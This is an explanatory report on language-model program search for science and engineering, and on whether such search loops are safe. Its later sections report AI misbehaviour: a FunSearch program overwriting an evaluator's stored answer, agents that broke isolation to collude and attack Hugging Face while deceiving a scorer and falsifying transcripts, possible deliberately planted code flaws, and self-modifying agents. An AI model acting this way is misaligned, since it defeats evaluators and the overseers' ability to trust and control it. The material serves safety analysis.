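The second premise also holds for both methods, provided the readable model is good enough to use. Google could choose code for Borg because a short rule worked well. On the human bandit task, anyone who only wanted the best predictions would still choose the network. Direct search avoids training a network, though DataDIVER's searches ran for up to 100,000 steps with a language model.

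The third premise is the most important difference. A direct search rejects a program if it fits the data badly. Distillation chooses the formula's form to match the network, so a mistake in the network can determine the form. Refitting the constants to the original data, as Cranmer and colleagues did, doesn't correct a wrong form. Scoring several distilled formulas on the original data would help, and would make distillation partly a direct search.

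Scoring a program doesn't make it readable, as DataDIVER's first stage showed, and people sometimes read a different version from the one that was scored. After simplification, another language model rewrote DataDIVER's programs with clearer names and comments. Software then compared the old and new versions on 100 random sequences of ten trials, and accepted a rewrite only if the outputs matched. This worked for 41 of 43 programs. Matching outputs are good evidence that a rewrite is faithful, but the test can miss differences that appear only in rare cases.

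### What networks do better

Networks can handle inputs that are hard to describe in a short program. Each trial in the bandit tasks consists of a choice, a reward and at most a few other facts, but Centaur can use the text of an experiment's instructions, and a network for photographs can start from millions of pixels. A readable program would first need another system, usually a network, to turn the text or pixels into useful quantities. Even the dark-matter network relied on other software to group the simulated matter into halos first.

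Networks are also easier to improve in small steps because training can follow gradients, whereas a tiny edit can break a program, as Jagadish and colleagues point out. DataDIVER gets some of this benefit by writing programs whose constants can be fitted with gradients, while the language model changes the programs' structure.

The line between networks and readable models is not always sharp. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) found that networks with one to four units often predict choices better than classical cognitive models. These networks are small enough for researchers to study how each unit changes from trial to trial. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* describes models in which theory determines the structure and networks learn the unknown functions within it. This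 is similar to the division into f and g in the dark-matter study.

### Networks as accuracy ceilings

A network can also help estimate how predictable behaviour is, even if no one intends to deploy it. Some choices are random, so no model can predict behaviour perfectly. If a person chooses left 70% of the time at random, even a perfect model has a normalised likelihood of only 0.54. This limit is called the noise ceiling. Researchers can't measure it directly in most experiments, but they can estimate it from the accuracy of a flexible network trained on a large dataset. A formula that scores far below the network must be missing some predictable part of the behaviour.

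Oh and Gobet describe two cases where a trained network helped reveal what existing theories had missed. A network trained on about 13,000 problems involving risky choices captured patterns that all 21 existing theories had missed. Another, trained on 82.8 million moves in the board game 4-in-a-row, exposed errors in a model of human planning that researchers couldn't detect from the raw data alone. Researchers find such errors by looking at the individual choices that the network predicts much better than the theory does.

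Networks can also show what kind of information a formula needs. *Flexible inference of learning rules from de novo learning data* (2025) used them to study how mice learn a task. Rules that depend only on the current trial can't capture the effects of earlier trials, so the study added a recurrent network, which carries information from one trial to the next. The networks predicted held-out data better than existing methods and showed that the mice's learning depended on past rewards.

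However, a network's accuracy is only a lower bound on what is predictable. DataDIVER's programs beat the networks on three datasets, which would be impossible if the networks had reached the highest possible accuracy. On the monkey data, a researcher who took the network's accuracy as the limit would have concluded that the hand-made model could not be improved.

An estimate of the ceiling can also fail outside the experiments it came from. Oh and Gobet fine-tuned language models of very different sizes on the data behind Centaur. On new participants in the same experiments, eight models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters all gave the actual choices an average probability of about 58% to 60%. On 18 new experiments, the range was 36% to 45%, and larger models were clearly better, with no sign of a ceiling. The close agreement on the familiar experiments suggests a ceiling there, though the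 models might also share a weakness.

### When several programs fit equally well

Different programs can make the same predictions, so a good fit doesn't identify the mechanism. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) measured this problem directly in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*. They studied wrong answers to ARC puzzles, in which people infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. A language model edited a correct program for each puzzle, and the search kept an edited version only if it reproduced a person's wrong answer exactly.

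The search reproduced 49% of the wrong answers, with a median of two different programs for each. For example, one puzzle requires people to find the least common object. A program that picks the rightmost object gives the right answer for the first two examples but not the third. In 1.7% of the reproduced attempts, the program fitted every example but gave a different answer from the official one, so the person's rule was arguably as valid as the intended one.

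LeGris and colleagues also reproduced about half of the errors made by several large reasoning models. This is a form of distillation, because the programs reproduce the behaviour of trained networks. It has the same ambiguity, since the programs show what could have produced an answer but not how a person or network reached it.

Distillation can add its own ambiguity. The message for the spring mixed the horizontal and vertical forces, and a different training run could produce a different mixture that works equally well. A scientist working on an unfamiliar problem could mistake one such mixture for a basic quantity.

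Parameters can be ambiguous too. If a program uses two parameters only as a product, values of 2 and 3 give the same predictions as 1 and 6, so neither parameter alone measures a trait of the person. DisCo looks for parameters that are strongly correlated across people and prompts the language model to remove or combine them. It keeps the simpler version if it fits about as well.

Agreement between independent runs is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same language model writes all the programs. Most of DataDIVER's monkey programs separated novelty from reward, but the model could have favoured the same textbook idea each time. New kinds of data are more informative, and Jagadish and colleagues suggest testing whether a program's internal quantities, such as the difference between expected and actual reward, also predict brain activity.

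Another option is to design an experiment for which the rival programs make different predictions. *AutoCog*, the system in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026), does this with language-model agents that each defend a different theory. It runs the experiments on people and uses the results to write a new theory. In a study of decision-making, it found that the value of a cue (a piece of information about an option) has a diminishing effect as it increases. A preregistered study with new participants then confirmed this, which is a stronger test than finding a pattern in existing data.

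### Choosing a route

Direct search is the better starting point when the inputs are few and have clear meanings, a short program can do the job, and the evaluator can score programs on the real task. Bandit tasks and job scheduling meet these conditions. Direct search is also preferable when people will act on the rule it finds, because the evaluator scores the same rule they will use.

Training a network first makes more sense when the inputs are raw or very numerous, or when the important quantities are hidden inside a sum, as in the dark-matter problem. This approach requires enough data and a network whose parts correspond to something meaningful. A formula meant to replace the network should be refitted and tested on the original data, including cases outside the training range. If the network will stay in use, the formula must also match it on the cases that matter.

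When the dataset is large and the set of inputs is simple, a trained network and a direct search are both worth using. The network gives a target for accuracy, and the search looks for the simplest program that comes close to it. If the program falls short, the choices that only the network predicts well show where to look for a missing variable or a longer memory. The target is provisional because the search may find a program that predicts better than the network.

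## Whether these search loops are safe, non-agentic tools

Direct search is appealing partly because it seems to avoid building an agent, a system that pursues goals through its own actions in the world. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, called the alternative "tool AI". His example was Google Maps, which works out and displays a route but leaves the driver to decide whether to follow it. FunSearch appears to fit this description, since it returns a program and stops. But AlphaEvolve's developers call it a coding agent, so each system has to be judged by what it can do.

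### Four signs of agency

Here, a system counts as more agentic the more of these four features it has: it works towards the same goal over many steps, remembers what it did earlier, chooses its own actions, and can affect things outside the search. Anyone who can see the system's prompts, tools and permissions can check most of this. The table compares the language models in each system on these features, including two of the agent-run searches from 2026.

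| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve | AgenticEvolve | AgentDiscover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent goal | No, each request is for one function | No, each request is for one set of edits | One task for a whole run | One task across many sessions |
| Memory | None of its own | None of its own | One long conversation | A database, plus saved tools and advice |
| Choice of actions | Writes a function | Edits marked blocks | Chooses edits, experiments and earlier programs | Also chooses the search strategy |
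| Outside access | None | None | Runs code, with no operating-system sandbox | Runs code in a sandbox |

A sandbox is a closed environment that keeps running code away from the rest of the computer.

The FunSearch loop as a whole has a memory and a lasting goal, because it stores programs and keeps raising their scores for days. But ordinary code with fixed rules runs the loop, and that code can only request another function from the language model, run it and store the result.

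AgenticEvolve gives the model much more control. Peng and colleagues keep one conversation going on each island for 30 submissions. When the conversation gets too long, the agent summarizes its findings and current plan and continues from the summary. In AgentDiscover, each new session inherits the database and any tools that earlier agents wrote. Farahbakhsh and colleagues can also add a second agent, which reads the records of past sessions and writes advice for later ones.

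Goals are the hardest feature to check. The prompt shows the goal people set, but training may have given the model other goals, which are hard to detect because the model is a black box.

### The case for safety

The argument that these loops are safe has four premises: people choose the problem and write the evaluator, the model only proposes text, the proposed programs run in isolation, and people can inspect the result before they use it.

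The first premise is true of all four systems, but defining the problem can be difficult. Google Cloud requires AlphaEvolve's users to supply working code and measures of success, not just a description in plain language. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve, found that some of them worked for many months to discover the constraints and rewards that led to valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues, who worked on 67 mathematical problems, needed only a few hours on average to set up a new one, probably because mathematicians had already defined the problems exactly.

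The second premise offers less protection than it seems to, because the model's text is code that the evaluator runs. FunSearch's model had no tools, yet one of its programs changed the stored answer in the evaluator's memory. Safety therefore depends heavily on the third premise, that the programs are isolated. The fourth premise is strongest for short functions and weaker for programs with hundreds of lines.

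Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, made a well-known proposal for safer AI in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argues that advanced AI need not be a single agent with its own goals. It could instead be "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each perform a bounded task, such as developing new services. AlphaEvolve fits this description well, since a customer brings a problem, pays for a limited search and receives a program. Drexler also expects AI to speed up its own development, through many separate improvements to tools and components rather than through one system that rewrites itself. He doesn't claim that every service is harmless, and some of his services are agents for particular jobs.

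Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world instead of acting in it. Its world model generates theories that explain the data, and another part uses these theories to answer questions. Both parts account for uncertainty to avoid overconfident answers.

Like a Scientist AI, these search loops are meant to generate theories, but they lack its main safeguards. A search for equations usually returns only the theory with the best score. For Kepler's planets, it might return only the tanh formula, whereas a Scientist AI should also report that other plausible theories make different predictions for Uranus. The loops also use language models trained to imitate or please people, and Bengio and colleagues are wary of such models.

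### Strong optimisation without an agent

A search can find powerful and unexpected solutions even if no part of it has its own goals. Dharna and colleagues quote David Silver, a developer of the Go program AlphaGo Zero, who describes how the program rediscovered corner openings that people had refined over many centuries, then dropped some of them in favour of new ones it had found, all within 40 days of self-play. A score for winning was enough to produce this. Dharna and colleagues argue that the same kind of optimisation also produces exploits, which satisfy a goal as written but not as intended.

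How dangerous a search loop is depends on what the evolved program can do. A packing rule only influences where items go, so the worst result is bad packing, however long the search runs, as long as the evaluator isolates the programs and people install only the rule. The risk is greater if the evolved program trades shares, controls a machine or is itself an agent, because actions that harm people could then earn a high score.

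### Hidden flaws in the code

Users can rely on the evaluator instead of trusting the language model's reasons for writing a program, but only for the properties the evaluator measures. Suppose a program misbehaves for one particular value of a 64-bit input. A million random tests have about a 1 in 18 trillion chance of including that value. If the tests miss it, the flaw doesn't lower the program's score, so selection doesn't favor programs without the flaw, and later programs can inherit it.

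Such a flaw can be an accident, like the division by zero in the printed Borg rule. A model could also insert a flaw deliberately if it had hidden goals or if somebody had tampered with it during training. None of the search studies discussed so far reports a deliberate flaw, but their tests mostly measured performance and would probably have missed one.

Reading a 15-line function is a reasonable defence, especially if the function can't open files or use the network. Longer programs need checks that don't depend on a reader noticing the problem, such as the Lean proofs for the quantum programs, which cover every input in the specification. But a proof that a program's output is correct doesn't rule out other effects, such as sending data elsewhere, unless the specification covers them too.

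### Harmful goals and careless users

The case for safety is mainly about accidents, because none of these safeguards prevents a user from choosing a harmful goal. The loop improves whatever the evaluator measures, and some harmful abilities are as easy to score as useful ones. Tamulevičius, a Google engineer, announced that AlphaEvolve was generally available on Google Cloud, so outside customers can now set its goals. A company that runs the search as a service can screen its customers' tasks, but nobody can screen what people do with open-source systems such as OpenEvolve. The need for working code and a reliable evaluator discourages casual misuse but not skilled misuse.

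The fourth premise also fails if people can inspect the code but don't. The temptation to skip inspection grows as evolved programs keep passing their tests and there are more of them to read. In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues wrote that AlphaEvolve had become a core component of Google's infrastructure and a regular tool for designing its next TPUs. Google's experts checked the circuit and the FlashAttention code in the original study, but the newer announcement doesn't describe how Google reviews the larger number of changes. A company can require a named engineer to approve code before deployment, but the engineer may still not read it closely.

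### Agents that leave the test environment

Inspecting the final program is enough only if nothing harmful happened during the search. Agents can cause harm during a run, as they did in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on a benchmark that scored their ability to exploit software flaws. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems.

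Mistakes in the benchmark made many of the agents' tasks impossible. These agents looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer, and METR concludes that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. Agents joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Agents pursuing a score may therefore act outside the environment in which people meant to test them.

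Agent-run program searches have several of the same features: a hidden evaluator, permission to run code, long runs and sometimes several agents in parallel. They can also involve impossible tasks, because many of the mathematical results that AlphaEvolve matched but could not beat may already be optimal. An agent told to beat an optimal result can't succeed honestly, so it may give up or look for another way to raise the score.

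FunSearch is much less exposed to this risk, because its model can't run a command, contact another copy of itself or continue a plan in the next request. A candidate program could still attack the evaluator, but only within its short time limit.

The incident shows that instructions about the scope of a task aren't a reliable barrier. It doesn't show how often agents would attack a computer system during a search for packings or equations. The benchmark asked the agents in the incident to break into software, so such an attack was close to their task.

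Records of the agents' actions are not a complete safeguard either. METR's investigators had over a thousand very long transcripts and delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. An agent-run search therefore needs logs that the agent can't change.

### How much AlphaEvolve improves itself

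If a search improves the system that runs it, the next search may be better. AlphaEvolve took a small step in this direction by finding a faster kernel that cut the training time of Gemini, the language model it uses, by 1%. Novikov and colleagues describe the gains as "moderate" and say they take months to reach the next version of AlphaEvolve.

Even an infinitely fast version of this kernel would have saved only about 5% of the training time, because the rest goes to other work. To keep improving, AlphaEvolve would have to find savings elsewhere. Suppose the first round saves 1% and each later round saves r times as much as the one before. As long as the savings remain small, their total approaches

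1% · (1 + r + r² + …) = 1%/(1 − r)

if r is below 1. The total is 2% for r = 0.5 and 10% for r = 0.9. Only if r is above 1 do the savings grow from round to round. Google hasn't published the series of measurements that would be needed to estimate r. A faster training run also doesn't automatically produce a better language model, though a company could spend the time it saves on more training.

Novikov and colleagues suggest a more direct form of feedback, in which Google would train the next language models on what AlphaEvolve discovers. They expect this to improve later versions of AlphaEvolve but report no experiment testing this.

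### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) evolves the code of an agent that writes code, including its own. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical system that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is beneficial. The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with tests on programming tasks.

The search began with a simple agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the software picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The new version then attempts 10 tasks, and if it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more and joins the archive. On the main benchmark, the best versions attempt another 140.

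After 80 rounds, the share of solved tasks rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of problems from real software projects. The improvements included a more precise editing tool and a procedure that tries several solutions and selects the best. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score on the 50 tasks used in the search rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. On the full benchmark it rose only from 14.2% to 30.7%, so almost a third of the apparent gain came from selecting on a small sample.

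The rest of the gain seems to be real, because it carried over to a benchmark and a language model that the search had not used. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score. When Zhang and colleagues replaced its language model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original agent with the same model.

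In a test for feedback, the original agent made every change to the other agents. This version improved quickly at first and then levelled off, while the full system kept improving. The difference suggests that agents better at programming were also better at improving agents.

It doesn't show that improvement was accelerating. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and the best agent remained behind the leading commercial systems of the time. The language model's weights stayed fixed, as did the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, which the agents weren't allowed to edit.

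Later systems relax some of these limits. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which takes account of how all of an agent's descendants perform, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can also edit the procedure that makes the changes. This could improve performance, but it removes a fixed part of the system that people might have relied on for control.

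On current evidence, program search does help improve the AI systems that run it, but only modestly. AlphaEvolve reduced the measured training time of its own underlying models by 1%, and the Darwin Gödel Machine made a fixed model more useful without improving the model itself. These results are weak evidence about the wider use of language models in AI research, where the effects could be larger.

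A poor evaluator can also do more harm when a system improves itself. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the benchmark leaves out safety, the loop could amplify unwanted behaviour over successive generations and make the code harder to understand. They ran the agents in sandboxes with time limits and restricted network access, recorded every change, and found no harmful behaviour. For future systems, they suggest including a component that the agent can't modify and that can stop the rest of the system.

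### What it costs to keep a loop tool-like

Gwern Branwen predicted in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would outperform tools, partly because agents can choose what data to collect and which calculations to run. The recent studies partly support this prediction. Preventing the language model from running code removes its most direct way to act outside the search, but also makes the results worse. In the bin-packing tests, AgenticEvolve lost its advantage over OpenEvolve when its agents couldn't run experiments.

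Peng and colleagues cite similar results from other systems. With one language model, SR-Scientist, an agent that looks for equations, closely fitted 63.6% of its problems when it could analyse the data and 35.7% when it couldn't. The drop was smaller with two other models. AHD Agent is a compromise, with two ready-made, read-only diagnostic tools that brought its solutions one to two percentage points closer to the optimum. The two systems' tasks differ too much to show how much of the benefit of free experimentation read-only tools can provide.

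Keeping the search strategy fixed makes the process easier to predict and audit, but it can also lead to worse results, as AgentDiscover's lead on the processor task suggests. Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that when the model controls the search, a stronger model improves both the programs and the strategy, so the disadvantage of a fixed strategy may grow as models improve.

Limiting the agent's memory may have fewer drawbacks. AgentDiscover already starts new sessions to save money, and Farahbakhsh and colleagues expect this to also free the agent from its earlier ideas. But an agent can leave plans or tools in the database, so for safety a person or a separate program would also have to check what passes from one session to the next, which would slow down the search.

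The evaluator should run separately in every design, with its test data hidden from the agent. Peng and colleagues also withhold most of the error messages, because a program could use them to leak information about the test data. This gives the agent less help with debugging, but they didn't measure the effect on the results. They acknowledge that their file restrictions don't fully replace an operating-system sandbox.

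Cutting off network access probably does little harm to a search when the problem is self-contained. The packing experiments needed only the current program and a script that generated test items. Losing access would hinder an agent that has to read research papers more, though people could supply a fixed collection in advance. Restricting the search to one short function limits hidden flaws, but AlphaEvolve's results on matrix multiplication were worse with that restriction.

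FunSearch's design is therefore the safest choice when a short function is enough and the budget allows many samples. For harder problems, an agent that experiments in a sandbox, without network access or control over the evaluator and logs, should keep much of the measured advantage. But it is still an agent, and its safety depends more on the sandbox than on how readable its final program is.
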